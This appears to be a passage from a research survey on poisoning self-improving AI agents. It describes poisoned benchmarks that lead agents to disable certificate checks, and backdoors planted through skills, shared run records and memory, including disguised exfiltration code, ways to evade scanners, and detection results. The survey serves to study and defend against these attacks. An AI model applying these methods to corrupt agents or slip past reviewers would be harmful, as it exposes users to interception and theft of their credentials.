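| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | Sonnet 4.5 | 0/30, 0/30 | – |

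Thirty solutions from one run all come from a single evolved agent, so the number of runs matters more than the number of solutions. In all three pairings of system and model that produced unsafe code and had clean runs for comparison, both poisoned agents were unsafe and both clean ones were safe. If the poison made no difference, this split would occur by chance one time in six for a single pairing and one time in 216 for all three. This is good evidence that the poisoned tasks caused the flaw, but two poisoned runs per pairing are too few to estimate reliably how often the attack works. An attack that succeeds in one run out of four would still succeed in both runs about 6% of the time.

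The attack worked on SICA and Hyperagents without any changes to either system. SICA edited the instructions it gives its own coding agent. In one Qwen run, it added code that recognises tasks involving HTTPS and inserts advice into the prompt, including to turn verification off for self-signed certificates. The model then turned verification off even for an address with a valid public certificate, with the explanation that "this is needed for self-signed certificates". Sonnet 4.5 wrote a directive to offer a way to disable verification "when needed", then disabled it in all 30 neutral solutions. SICA's review committee approved these directives, and a later section examines why.

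Hyperagents' meta agent put similar directives into the task agent's standing guidelines, by the third generation in one run and by the second in the other. Roesner and Kohno could run Hyperagents only on Sonnet 4.5, because the other models they tried, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, produced empty or broken patches.

Someone who read only SICA's conditional directives might have considered them harmless, since a competent programmer could follow them safely. The flaw appeared when the model applied them to a task that didn't meet the condition. To find it, a developer would have to run the changed agent on neutral tasks and inspect the code it wrote.

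The Darwin Gödel Machine changed itself in a different way, by writing tools that give the agent ready-made code. Such a tool does harm only if it produces unsafe code by default and the agent calls it. Qwen3.5-397B met both conditions, writing unsafe tools in both poisoned runs and calling them in 59 of 60 neutral solutions. The model gpt-oss-120b wrote an unsafe tool in one of its two runs but never called it, and the code it wrote itself was safe. Sonnet 4.5 was more careful, writing a tool in one run that searched for the missing authority certificates and a tool in the other that could disable the check only on request.

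These careful responses lowered the agents' scores. The two Sonnet 4.5 agents passed 20% and 40% of the poisoned benchmark, the two gpt-oss-120b agents passed 40% and 60%, and both Qwen agents passed all of it. A developer choosing among the three models by benchmark score would have picked Qwen, the unsafe one.

One of the clean Qwen runs also produced a tool with an option to switch off verification, though the agent never used it on the neutral tasks. Finding such an option in an evolved agent therefore does not prove poisoning.

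### The Darwin Gödel Machine's diagnosis prompt

In early trials, the unaltered Darwin Gödel Machine never proposed the kind of tool the attack needs. Its diagnosis prompt tells the model to focus on "general coding abilities" that help in any repository, and to avoid fixes for a single issue or hard-coded task details. The model still received the records of failed downloads, but it proposed changes to the agent's working habits, such as a testing loop or a better way to edit files, which don't affect how the agent handles certificates.

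The system's designers explained to reviewers of their paper that they had written the instruction to prevent over-specialisation. Roesner and Kohno believe its protection against poisoning was accidental.

To study the rest of the attack, they removed three passages from the prompt and added three of their own. In the new passages, they told the model that helpers for a recurring type of problem were welcome, and that where the agent keeps rewriting the same lines, the most valuable improvement is a tool that writes those lines into its solutions. These changes push the model hard towards the tool the attack needs, and the attacker in their threat model could not have made them. The results in the table show what can happen to a similar system with a more permissive prompt, not a successful attack on the published system.

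SICA's improvement prompt asks the system to get better at writing code, and Hyperagents instructs its meta agent to modify any part of the codebase. Neither prompt discourages changes that suit only the benchmark, and the attack worked on both systems. However, Roesner and Kohno varied the harness and the model together, so they don't claim that the prompts account for the difference. Sonnet 4.5, the only model they ran on all three systems, resisted the attack in the Darwin Gödel Machine even with the permissive prompt, but not in the other two. This may be partly because a line in the agent's instructions affects every task, while a tool does nothing until the agent calls it.

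A prompt that asks for general improvements, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's does, would discourage the nightly coding assistant from writing skills for build tools that it repeatedly fails to use, which is part of its job. The published prompt asks for general capabilities, such as better testing. If a prompt instead asked for general versions of specific fixes, a model might shorten "switch the check off for self-signed certificates" to "switch the check off", which would help the attacker. No experiment has compared the two wordings.

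### Tasks where HTTPS is incidental

The ten neutral tasks were simple variations on fetching a web address, much like the benchmark, so an agent might have learned to recognise that kind of exercise and still write safe code elsewhere. Roesner and Kohno therefore wrote five more tasks in which a secure connection is only a small part of the work: installing a package, fetching a user's picture, checking for an update, finding a city's coordinates and reporting a measurement. Each task had two versions of its description, one that included the words "over HTTPS" and one in which the web address was the only clue that the connection should be secure. Each agent solved every task three times.

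| System and model | Run | Unsafe, "over HTTPS" in description | Unsafe, address only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (altered), Qwen3.5-397B | 1 | 15/15 | 12/15 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (altered), Qwen3.5-397B | 2 | 14/15 | 14/15 |
| SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | 1 | 14/15 | 10/15 |
| SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | 2 | 13/15 | 11/15 |
| SICA, Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 15/15 | 15/15 |
| Hyperagents, Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 15/15 | 15/15 |
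| Hyperagents, Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 15/15 | 15/15 |

The unevolved agents wrote no unsafe solutions to these tasks. The poisoned agents still solved the tasks correctly, so a user who asked for an update checker would receive one that worked. Removing the words "over HTTPS" reduced the number of unsafe solutions from the agents built on Qwen from 56 of 60 to 47 of 60. It made no difference to the agents built on Sonnet 4.5, the stronger model, which applied the bad directive more consistently.

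Giving a task a name that suggested security did not reliably help either. A poisoned Hyperagents agent still disabled the check when asked to write a function called "secure_fetch". Roesner and Kohno suggest that fuller security instructions in the task description might have more effect, but they did not test this.

### Token signatures and configuration files

Two more benchmarks tested whether the method works for flaws other than disabled certificate checks. The first concerns JSON Web Tokens, small packets of data with a digital signature that lets a server detect tampering. A server that skips the signature check will accept forged tokens. In the poisoned tasks, the verification key was wrong, so the agent had to skip the check to read the data and pass the tests.

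The second benchmark uses YAML, a common format for configuration files. A widely used Python library has a safe loader for these files and an unsafe one that lets a malicious file run code. The poisoned tasks rewarded the unsafe loader. Roesner and Kohno ran each benchmark once on each system and tested the resulting agent on neutral tasks. The original agents had all solved these neutral tasks safely.

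| System and model | Skipped the token signature check | Avoided the safe file loader |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (altered), Qwen3.5-397B | 43/48 | 30/30 |
| SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | 15/48 | 9/30 |
| Hyperagents, Sonnet 4.5 | 35/48 | 23/30 |

The token results are weaker than the certificate results because the agents learned narrower rules. The Darwin Gödel Machine's tool skipped the signature check when a task used words like "read" but kept it for words like "verify". SICA's directive was to skip the check unless the task explicitly called for verification, and under Hyperagents' guidelines, most token tasks needed it off. All the poisoned agents kept the check on two extra tasks whose names suggested security. A developer who tested only functions with names like "authenticate_user" would have found nothing wrong.

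For the configuration files, SICA and Hyperagents ended up using a third loader, which is less dangerous than the unsafe one but can still expose some applications. CertCheck had no such middle option, and Roesner and Kohno think this explains the difference.

The experiments on these two benchmarks included no clean evolutions. Comparing the evolved agents with the originals shows that evolution changed the behaviour, but evolving on any set of token or configuration tasks might have had the same effect, even without the poison. The certificate experiments are much stronger evidence because they included clean runs.

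### Flaws that did not spread

Roesner and Kohno began with five candidate flaws and dropped three. A full run of the Darwin Gödel Machine needs about 1,000 model calls, so they first tested each stage of the attack separately. They checked that the starting agent wrote the flaw on poisoned tasks but not on clean ones. They then ran the altered diagnosis 40 times on the agent's records and counted how often it proposed a tool containing the flaw. For the two remaining flaws, they had the agent build 24 of the proposed tools and counted how many still contained the flaw. Each cell gives the count for gpt-oss-120b, then for Qwen3.5-397B.

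| Flaw | Proposed, of 40 | Kept when built, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing access check on restricted records | 0, 0 | – |
| Running untrusted text as code | 1, 2 | – |
| Following redirects to forbidden sites | 0, 2 | – |
| Disabled certificate check | 11, 10 | 19, 22 |
| Hidden command that returns every record | 7, 9 | 5, 6 |

On clean tasks, gpt-oss-120b already left out the access check in six of ten attempts, and Qwen3.5-397B failed to check redirects in eight of ten, so an attacker could do little to make these two failures more common.

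On the first three benchmarks, the diagnosis removed the flaw. The agent's records were full of code that ran untrusted text, but the diagnosis recommended "a safe eval wrapper", a tool that would do the same job without the danger. This was possible because safe code also passed those benchmarks' tests, whereas only flawed code passed CertCheck's. An attacker who can only supply flawed examples is therefore much weaker than one who can make safe code fail.

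The fifth flaw was a backdoor, a hidden command that makes a function return every record it holds. When the tests did not require the backdoor, no agent spread it to neutral tasks. When the tests required it, one of two runs on the Darwin Gödel Machine with Qwen3.5-397B produced an agent that wrote it into 12 of 30 neutral solutions, and most of that agent's other solutions were too malformed to run. SICA and Hyperagents produced no backdoor in one run each. Both correctly identified the missing command as the reason they failed, then proposed better ways to discover hidden requirements. The models seem to have treated the backdoor as specific to one project, whereas disabling certificate checks is a common practice in real code.

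### Conditions that allowed the attack

From these successes and failures, Roesner and Kohno drew up a list of conditions that were enough for the attack in their experiments, though perhaps not all necessary. Five of them concern the flaw, the benchmark and the model:

- **Pressure:** The tests require or reward the flaw, and their error messages lead the agent to it.
- **Invisibility:** Code with the flaw still works on ordinary tasks, so nothing penalises it there.
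- **Few cues:** The task descriptions don't reveal when the flaw is needed, so the agent adopts a broad rule.
- **Familiarity:** The model already knows the unsafe code as a standard idiom and is willing to write it.
- **A safe default:** The model normally writes the secure version. If it didn't, it would pass the poisoned tasks at once and have nothing to improve.

A cautious model fails the poisoned benchmark, and those failures push the agent to change itself. Caution therefore protects the agent only if the model is also cautious when it proposes changes, as Sonnet 4.5 was in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

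The other two conditions are that the harness doesn't steer the agent away from benchmark-specific changes and that its self-improvement instructions don't mention security. All three systems lacked security instructions, so the experiments don't show what effect such instructions would have.

Roesner and Kohno also used the list to design new attacks. They gave it to Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which suggested further flaws and wrote candidate benchmarks under their direction. This process produced the token and configuration-file attacks. An attacker could presumably do the same, so building a poisoned benchmark may not take much specialist effort.

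### Over-generalisation and ordinary overfitting

Self-improving agents adopt overly broad rules without any attacker. A system overfits when it improves on the tasks that guide its changes but not on other tasks of the kind it is meant to handle. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, describe a typical self-improving harness, whose selection step amounts to

$$\hat{S}_D(H_{t+1}) = \max_{H \in C_t} \hat{S}_D(H).$$

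Here $C_t$ is the set of candidates at round $t$, which are the current harness and its proposed replacements. $H_{t+1}$ is the harness for the next round, and $\hat{S}_D$ is the measured score on a finite set of tasks $D$. The system keeps whichever harness scores highest. It also bases each new set of proposals on results from the same $D$, so over many rounds the search can find rules that work well on those tasks but on few others.

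An idealised comparison of two rules applies this to CertCheck. Under rule A the agent always switches the certificate check off. Under rule B it does so only when the task description mentions a self-signed certificate. Every CertCheck server has a self-signed certificate and no description mentions one, so rule A passes every task and rule B fails every task. On ordinary tasks with valid certificates, functions written under either rule download the page:

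$$\hat{S}_{\text{bench}}(A) = 1, \quad \hat{S}_{\text{bench}}(B) = 0, \quad \hat{S}_{\text{ordinary}}(A) = \hat{S}_{\text{ordinary}}(B).$$

Rule A wins on the benchmark and ties everywhere else. The harm it does, exposing users to interception, is not part of $\hat{S}$.

Ordinary overfitting also begins with a rule that happens to fit all of $D$. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that unrestricted search often hard-codes task-specific shortcuts and brittle keyword triggers. The Darwin Gödel Machine's token tool relied on such a trigger, using the words "read" and "verify" to decide whether to check a signature.

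An ordinary overfitted rule usually fails to help on other tasks, so testing it on them can reveal the overfitting. Xia and colleagues found that four earlier methods kept little of their gain on different office-work benchmarks, and several ended up below the harness they had started from. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared harness evolution with using a similar amount of computation on the tasks themselves. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, evolution did no better and generalised poorly. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, task-specific changes beat the search baseline by 80%, so specialisation can be worthwhile where a developer wants it.

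Roesner and Kohno suggest that an agent that resists poisoning will probably also be better at self-improvement in general, because both depend on avoiding changes that suit only the benchmark. This is plausible for the proposal stage, where the Darwin Gödel Machine's prompt served both purposes. It is less convincing for evaluation. Held-out tasks that measure only whether code works will expose a useless shortcut, but the certificate flaw doesn't lower an agent's score on them, so a poisoned agent can generalise well by that measure. Roesner and Kohno also propose that developers supplement any benchmark they don't trust with their own tasks, which reward properties such as security. In the comparison above, such tasks would give rule A a lower score than rule B.

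Existing methods against overfitting may help, but no experiment has tested them against this attack. Xia and colleagues have the model that proposes edits also review each one before scoring and reject any that contains task names, answers or benchmark-specific logic. With this and other restrictions, their system gained 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where it evolved, and 1.8 on SWE-bench Verified, which was not used in its evolution. But such a critic might accept a directive to disable certificate checks for all HTTPS tasks as a general improvement, because the directive names no task and contains no answer.

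Shah and Kathrotia recommend linking each edit to a failure that recurs across many runs, which prevents an agent from writing rules for chance failures. A poisoned benchmark can easily satisfy that requirement because the attacker decides how often the failure recurs.

### Diluted poison and separate test sources

In every experiment by Roesner and Kohno, all of the benchmark's tasks were part of the attack. This concentrated the failures on one cause but made the poison easy to notice, since anyone inspecting five exercises with self-signed certificates could see what they had in common. A real attacker would probably prefer to hide a few poisoned tasks in a large, reputable collection. Roesner and Kohno did not test this and call it an open question.

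The attack would be weaker if only a few tasks were poisoned, say five of 500. A system that deals with the agent's most common failures first might never reach the failures on those five. Disabling the check would also raise the score by at most one percentage point, which random variation between runs could hide. But disabling it would not lower the score on the other 495 tasks, because unsafe code passes them too. Self-Harness accepts any edit that gains on one set of tasks without losing on the other, so a single extra pass could be enough for the edit to be accepted.

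*When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. In its experiments, mixing a limited number of poisoned tasks into clean ones led agents that learn skills to store hidden malicious rules, a type of attack covered in the next section. The attacker refined the poisoned tasks through repeated trials on a substitute agent, so the result does not show whether a diluted CertCheck would work on the three coding systems.

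Sonnet 4.5 was a leading model in late 2025, and newer models may be more or less vulnerable. Roesner and Kohno have released their code, experiment logs and clearly labelled benchmark generators, which others could use to test those models. No independent replication or published reply appears to exist yet.

The attack on the research systems also depended on those systems taking their failures and their scores from the same benchmark, so that one poisoned file corrupts both. Developers can avoid this design. The nightly coding assistant diagnoses failures from the day's customer runs and uses its standard tasks only for scoring. Poisoned scoring tasks would reward a proposal to disable certificate checks, but the assistant would first have to generate that proposal from customers' records. An attacker could try to prompt the proposal by filing complaints about failed downloads, but would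 then have to compromise two sources.

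## Poisoned experience, memory and skills

An agent that learns from its daily work can store a harmful lesson even if every benchmark it uses is clean. It may keep the lesson as a memory, which is a record or note it looks up when a similar task comes up, or as a skill, which a model writes after studying past runs.

*When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that write skills. SkillClaw collects sessions from many users, and a model decides whether to refine an existing skill, create a new one or do nothing. SkillClaw then shares the result with every user. Trace2Skill has separate models study successful and failed runs, then merges their findings into a skill over several stages. Some coding agents write a new tool during each task without first collecting past experience. In the self-modification loop, writing a skill is the proposal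 and storing it is the commit. Many of these systems do little or no evaluation between the two steps.

Outsiders' material can enter through the tasks users submit, and a shared system may pool the records of those runs. It can also enter through public libraries, where anyone may have written the skills. Repeated ordinary interaction also fills the memory, which can weaken an agent's safeguards even without an attacker, as a later section explains.

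### Submitting tasks

*When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin et al.) presents BadEvolve, an attack that needs only the ability to submit tasks. It plants a backdoor, here a rule that stays inactive until a chosen trigger appears. The attacker adds the trigger to ordinary tasks, along with an instruction for what to do when it is present. The agent solves these tasks as told, which produces genuine records of it following the rule. The model that writes skills extracts the recurring pattern from these records and stores it. Later, a task that contains the trigger without the instruction sets off the behaviour.

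In one harmless test version, the trigger was a reference number in a table's caption, and the agent had to print the number next to its answer. The chance of success on a triggered task is a product of four rates:

$$P(\text{success}) = p_I \cdot p_{A|I} \cdot p_{F|A} \cdot p_{E|F}.$$

Here $p_I$ is how often the rule gets into a skill (induction), $p_{A|I}$ how often the agent then loads that skill (activation), $p_{F|A}$ how often it then follows the rule (following), and $p_{E|F}$ how often following the rule has the intended effect. The attacker tests the attack on their own copy of the system. Over five rounds, a language model rewrites the instruction to fix whichever stage is failing, discards rewrites that make the attack less effective, and keeps notes on them.

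In one rehearsal, the rule made it into a skill in only two of five runs. The agent always obeyed it in those runs, so the attack succeeded 40% of the time. The system had dropped the rule because it had "no impact on answer correctness". When the attacker's model rephrased the rule as a step in reading the table, the success rate rose to 79.5%. The backdoor in Roesner and Kohno's benchmark experiments mostly failed to spread because the models treated it as a quirk of one project. Careful wording can apparently keep a model from dismissing an instruction on such grounds.

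Lin and colleagues tested four skill-writing systems running on Kimi K2.5. The tasks involved editing spreadsheets (SpreadsheetBench) and answering questions about Wikipedia tables (WikiTQ) and US Treasury bulletins (OfficeQA). They compared BadEvolve with TBA, an earlier attack designed for an attacker with the same access (Luo, Wang and Shu, 2026, *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*). TBA builds its tasks from a fixed recipe. Each cell gives the success rate of BadEvolve, then of TBA.

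| System | SpreadsheetBench | WikiTQ | OfficeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace2Skill | 92.0%, 27.0% | 69.0%, 18.7% | 69.3%, 46.3% |
| SkillGrad | 90.7%, 30.3% | 96.7%, 0% | 62.3%, 1.3% |
| SkillOpt | 100%, 97.3% | 66.7%, 33.3% | 85.3%, 47.0% |
| A-Evolve | 59.3%, 31.3% | 98.7%, 95.7% | 65.7%, 23.3% |

BadEvolve averaged 79.6% and TBA 37.6%. A third attack, which rewrote its instruction using only the final success rate, averaged 27.8%. Each figure is a mean of three runs, and many are close to two thirds or 100%, which suggests that a run usually learned the rule completely or not at all.

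SkillOpt keeps a change only if the score on held-out tasks does not fall. This check did little to stop the attack, because an extra line next to a correct answer does not lower the score. On average, poisoned agents scored only 1.1 percentage points lower on clean tasks than agents that had evolved without the poison.

Making the agent give wrong answers was harder. With A-Evolve on the Wikipedia questions, the trigger changed 80.0% of the answers that Kimi would otherwise have got right to wrong ones, and 54.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. With Trace2Skill and Kimi, the rate was 34.0%. The poisoned tasks presented the error as a final step in the calculation. One agent correctly added 11 and 13 to get 24, then followed its skill and answered 25.

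The attacker does not need to know which model the victim uses, since rehearsing on other models still gave an average success rate of 84.6%. But the attacker must know how the system writes skills, have a copy of its clean tasks and get the trigger into later tasks. The experiments mixed 20 poisoned tasks with only 40 or 50 clean ones, and a customer of the nightly coding assistant would rarely supply such a large share of a night's material. Lin and colleagues did not test any defences.

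### Publishing a skill for the agent to copy

*EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who publishes skills in a public library. Such libraries already contain malicious skills. An audit cited in the paper found 157 among 98,380. Usually the victim has to run the attacker's skill, but the EvoMal attack only needs the agent to read it. Before each task, the agent reads a few stored skills and writes a new one, often using what it has read as a template. If the template contains harmful code, the new skill may contain it too. The agent then runs the new skill and stores it under a name it chooses.

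Each planted skill was a working helper, such as one that runs tests, wrapped in what looked like routine usage tracking. A comment claimed that the wrapper was mandatory, and the wrapper sent passwords and keys to the attacker. Wu and colleagues put eight of these among 232 harmless skills and gave the agent 153 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that involved programming tools. For each task, it saw the five skills whose descriptions matched best. Their main measure, the self-poisoning rate, is the share of tasks in which the agent stored a new skill containing the planted pattern:

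$$\text{self-poisoning rate} = \Pr[\text{planted skill shown}] \times \Pr[\text{copied} \mid \text{shown}].$$

A planted skill appeared in 78.4% of tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Pro copied it in 53.3% of those, giving a self-poisoning rate of 41.8% across all tasks. All six models copied the pattern, at rates 18 to 32 percentage points above a control that used the same helpers with no wrapper or harmful code. Almost every copy ran and contacted the attacker's test server. When Wu and colleagues removed the wrapper but kept the harmful code, DeepSeek still copied the code in 11.1% of tasks.

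They then tested whether removing the planted skills would end the infection. In each of five further rounds, they replaced half of the library with skills the agent had just written. The last column gives the self-poisoning rate in the fifth round as a multiple of the starting rate, after they had withdrawn the planted skills.

| Model | Self-poisoning rate | Descriptions aimed at one type of task | Change after removal |
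|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.8% | 55.3% | × 0.02 |
| Devstral Small 2 | 37.3% | 55.3% | × 0.92 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 36.6% | 63.5% | × 1.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.5% | 35.3% | × 1.19 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 20.3% | 35.3% | × 0.50 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.3% | 47.1% | × 0.03 |

The third column gives the rates when the attacker rewrote the descriptions to suit one family of tasks. It covers only the 85 tasks in three families, so the rise from the second column may partly reflect easier targets. The highest rate for a single family, 86.7%, comes from 15 tasks on which the control already scored 46.7%.

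After removal, Qwen3's self-poisoning rate rose to 68%, while DeepSeek's and MiniMax's fell almost to zero. Qwen3 wrote general helpers that kept matching later tasks, whereas DeepSeek and MiniMax wrote narrow ones that later tasks did not retrieve. Wu and colleagues describe this with a reproduction number like those used for epidemics:

$$\rho = c \cdot q \cdot \phi,$$

where $c$ is the chance that the agent copies an infected skill it sees, $q$ the number of tasks per round that retrieve the skill, and $\phi$ the share of new skills that stay in the library. An infection should grow if $\rho$ is above 1 and die out if it is below. This explains why copying alone isn't enough, but it predicted the outcomes poorly. The estimates were above 1 for all six models, yet the infection shrank in four of them. DeepSeek's estimate was 5.51 and its observed growth factor about 0.46 per round. Wu and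 colleagues think that DeepSeek's infected skills matched the same few tasks and crowded one another out.

The set-up favoured the attack because the agent had to write a reusable tool for every task and could read stored skills but not call them. Across all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, DeepSeek's rate was 25.8%. The experiments ran in a sandbox with fake credentials, but the attack worked about as well on two production coding agents, OpenHands and Claude Code, with DeepSeek as their model.

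### Contributing records of past runs

Other attacks require the attacker to insert finished records into the material an agent learns from. This is realistic for SkillClaw, where users contribute sessions to a shared pool. For a system that learns only from its own runs, the attacker would have to compromise a dataset or logging service. Neither of the two attacks below lets the attacker edit skills directly.

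In PoisonedEvolution, an attack by Chen and colleagues, the attacker alters records of real tasks so that the agent appears to meet an obstacle, take a harmful step and then succeed. For systems that learn from failures, the altered records instead make the failure look like the result of omitting that step. A model that compares the records will tend to credit the step and write it into a skill. The attack succeeds only if the records pass any filter, the model judges the step to be a reusable lesson, and the step survives summarising and merging.

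With three altered records in a batch of 30, the step entered the skill in 546 of 600 trials on SkillClaw (91.0%) and 369 of 600 on Trace2Skill (61.5%). Three altered records in a batch of 100 succeeded in 22 of 25 trials, while a single altered record succeeded much less often. The number of matching records seems to matter more than their share of the batch, so a defender can't rely on a large pool of honest users to dilute the altered records.

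These figures measure only the contents of the skill file. Chen and colleagues never had an agent carry out the harmful steps, and they switched off SkillClaw's optional quality checks. They also used harmless stand-ins, such as deleting files in one temporary folder, which a model may accept more readily than the real attack.

In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether turning a record into a skill hides its harmful purpose. They wrote 65 records in which an action such as sending data outside the company appeared as a backup or other routine job. A language model acting as judge flagged 98.5% of the records, but only 11.4% of the 264 skills that a system called SkillX extracted from them. With a second system, Anything2Skill, detection fell from 100% to 44.4%.

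Part of this drop may come from how the study counted skills, since SkillX produced about four per record and some may have left out the harmful action. The reported attack success rates were 56.2% on SkillX and 89.2% on Anything2Skill. An attack counted as successful if the system selected a skill for a task and at least one of the study's two detectors, the judge or a pattern matcher, flagged that skill. The rates therefore exclude skills that neither detector flagged. All the tests used one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and none measured harm in a live agent.

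After Ying and colleagues deleted the poisoned records, 80.0% of the attacks still worked, because the system stores skills separately. So an operator who finds a bad record also has to find every skill based on it.

One mode of Anything2Skill learns only from users' messages. It produced skills from 7 of the 65 disguised records, because the harmful actions were in the agent's messages. This restriction would also discard much of what a coding agent could learn from its own work.

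### Scanning submitted files

Libraries usually protect their users by checking what people upload, but in EvoMal the agent itself writes the harmful code in a new file. Wu and colleagues ran four detectors on the planted skills and on the agent's copies: a blocklist of all the planted skills' names, Bandit (an open-source scanner for insecure Python code), and two classifiers from Meta.

| Detector | Planted skills caught | False alarms in library | Agent's copies caught | False alarms on agent's clean skills |
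|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name blocklist | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bandit | 100% | 8% | 85% | 19% |
| Bandit, after the attacker changes one line | 25% | 8% | 7% | 19% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 25% | 1% | 2% | 7% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 47% | 11% | 43% |

Bandit recognised only the command that sent the data out, so a different command for the same job defeated it. Wu and colleagues also proved a general limit. Let $D$ be any defence that examines only what the attacker submitted and which stored skills the agent calls by name. Once a planted skill gets past $D$ and the model reads it,

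$$\Pr[\text{copy} \mid \text{read}, D] = \Pr[\text{copy} \mid \text{read}].$$

The proof is short, since such a defence never inspects the new file and does not affect how the agent writes it. The theorem does not cover scanners that read the agent's own skills, but the table shows that the ones tested did badly because they could not reliably recognise the harmful code.

Scanning a new skill just before the agent stores it protects later tasks but not the current one. Wu and colleagues tried such a filter. No infected skill entered the library, but the agent had already run the new code during the task, and the harmful part had contacted the attacker's server in 49 of 153 tasks.

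### A backdoor that waits for memory to grow

Zou, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *EVOLVATTACK*, describe an attack that needs the most unusual access of all, the power to poison the data used to fine-tune the agent's model. The victim is an agent that operates apps and websites by looking at screenshots. At each step $t$ it retrieves relevant entries $C_t$ from its memory $M_t$, chooses an action $y_t$ and saves the result:

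$$C_t = f_{ret}(M_t, q_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = f_{upd}(M_t, y_t),$$

where $q_t$ is the user's instruction. The trigger is a small coloured patch on the screen. An ordinary backdoored model would misbehave whenever it saw the patch, so a tester who knew the trigger could expose it. Zou and colleagues trained the model to need a second condition as well:

| | Memory empty or clean | Memory contains the harmful action |
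|---|---|---|
| **No patch** | Normal | Normal |
| **Patch** | Normal, with rare exceptions | Harmful |

The model rarely takes the harmful action, but when it does, the agent saves the action to memory. The next time the patch appears, the agent may retrieve that entry, which makes the model more likely to repeat the action, creating another entry. The model's weights stay the same throughout.

In a simulated memory, the attack on Qwen2.5-VL-3B never succeeded before memory grew and always succeeded afterwards. Against two other small models, it reached success rates of 84% to 100%. An attack that poisoned memory through the agent's inputs succeeded 23% of the time before memory grew and at most 37% afterwards, and one that inserted entries directly succeeded 10% of the time. Zou and colleagues also ran four complete agent programs on recorded screenshots instead of live apps. The backdoor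 first fired at rounds 3, 20, 20 and 21, and all four agents eventually obeyed the trigger every time.

A test of a freshly installed agent will therefore miss the backdoor even if the tester shows it the right patch. Giving the agent a realistic but clean memory doesn't help much either, because the backdoor also requires a memory of the harmful action itself. A tester would have to run the agent for many steps, let it save its own results and include the trigger to expose the backdoor. The backdoor fired within the first ten rounds in only one of Zou and colleagues' four runs.

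Cleaning the memory did not fix the model. After Zou and colleagues removed every harmful entry at round 13 of one run, the attack's success rate returned to 100%. Adding clean entries once had no lasting effect, while adding them continuously held the rate to about 50%. If the nightly coding assistant's model came from an unreliable supplier, the company would therefore have to replace the model as well as clear the assistant's records.

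### Defences and their costs

The easiest defence to deploy against EvoMal is a short passage in the agent's main instructions, which Wu and colleagues call a counter-prompt. It warns that code in retrieved skills may be falsely labelled as mandatory, and tells the agent to copy only what the task needs. It lowered the self-poisoning rate to at most 1.8% in the main tests and 6.7% (one task out of 15) in the worst case. It also remained effective when the attacker renamed or reworded the wrapper. General advice to be careful left the rate at about 30%.

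The passage had little effect on the agents' ordinary work. No model completed significantly fewer tasks, though the share of harmless helpers that agents copied fell by up to 11.7 percentage points. But the passage describes the features of this particular attack, and Wu and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who knows its exact text. It also isn't designed for BadEvolve, in which the harmful rule arrives as part of the task.

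Their second defence is a signed quarantine, which doesn't depend on the model's judgement. A curator signs every skill that the agent may retrieve, and everything the agent writes goes into a separate store that it cannot search. If nobody can forge the signature and quarantined text doesn't leak back through logs or memory summaries, an infected skill has a negligible chance of reaching a later task. The quarantine doesn't prevent the first infection if the curator signs a malicious skill by mistake, or stop new code from running during the task that produced it.

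The agent cannot learn from its skills while they are in quarantine. A curator could review them and release the good ones, but safety would then depend on how often the curator makes mistakes. The nightly coding assistant would hold new skills for an engineer to review, as it already does with changes to harness code.

Provenance records make cleanup easier. If the harness saves the source records behind each skill, an operator who deletes a poisoned record can also find and remove the skills based on it, a step missing from the SkillJack experiment. For EvoMal, the harness would also have to log which skills the agent had read while writing each new one, because nothing else connects a copy to its template. Provenance can also inform approval. Chen and colleagues explored a gate that considers how varied the sources behind a new lesson are, but only in a pilot, and an attacker with several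 accounts could imitate independent users.

Limiting what generated skills may do would reduce the harm from the poisoned copies that get through. A new skill that runs without network access or credentials cannot send passwords to anyone. A developer could grant these permissions one by one after review, though this would delay skills that need them. But such limits would not stop a skill from adding 1 to every answer, because answering requires no special permission.

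Another option is to check the agent's inputs and actions while it works. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents one such defence, HARD, in which a language model studies failed runs and rewrites the checks. In tests that began with memory or skills already poisoned, 6.7% of attacks through memory and 10.2% of attacks through skills succeeded. Hand-written defences let through between 13% and 66%, depending on the type of attack. With HARD in place, agents still completed 91.9% to 95.0% of ordinary tasks. But HARD is itself a self-modification loop that learns from failures, so its records and changes need protection too.

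Developers can also test a copy of an agent loaded with memory and skills from actual use. They would let the copy continue to save its results and compare its behaviour at several points with that of a fresh installation. This takes far more computation than a single test, and it may expose customers' data to the testers. It would reveal harm that appears in ordinary tasks, including harm from lessons the agent learned by accident, but it would still miss a backdoor whose trigger never comes up during the test.

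## Weaknesses in the tests and reviews that decide which changes are kept

A harmful proposal affects later runs only if the system keeps it, which depends on evaluation and approval. Developers build these stages from automatic tests, reviews by language models and reviews by people, and each kind of check has its own gaps.

| Check | What it works from | What it misses | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
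| Automatic tests | Results on a set of tasks | Harm that changes no result | Whoever writes the tasks, and any version of the system that can reach the answers or the scorer's inputs |
| Model reviewer | The change, usually with the diagnosis and scores | Facts missing from that material, and errors its model shares with the proposer's | Whoever influenced the records behind the diagnosis |
| Human approver | Much the same material, plus outside knowledge | Whatever there is no time to check | The same people, and the proposer through the size and number of its proposals |

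### How selection by score rewards exploits

A test score only approximates what developers want from a system. As a simple model, write the measured score of version $v$ as

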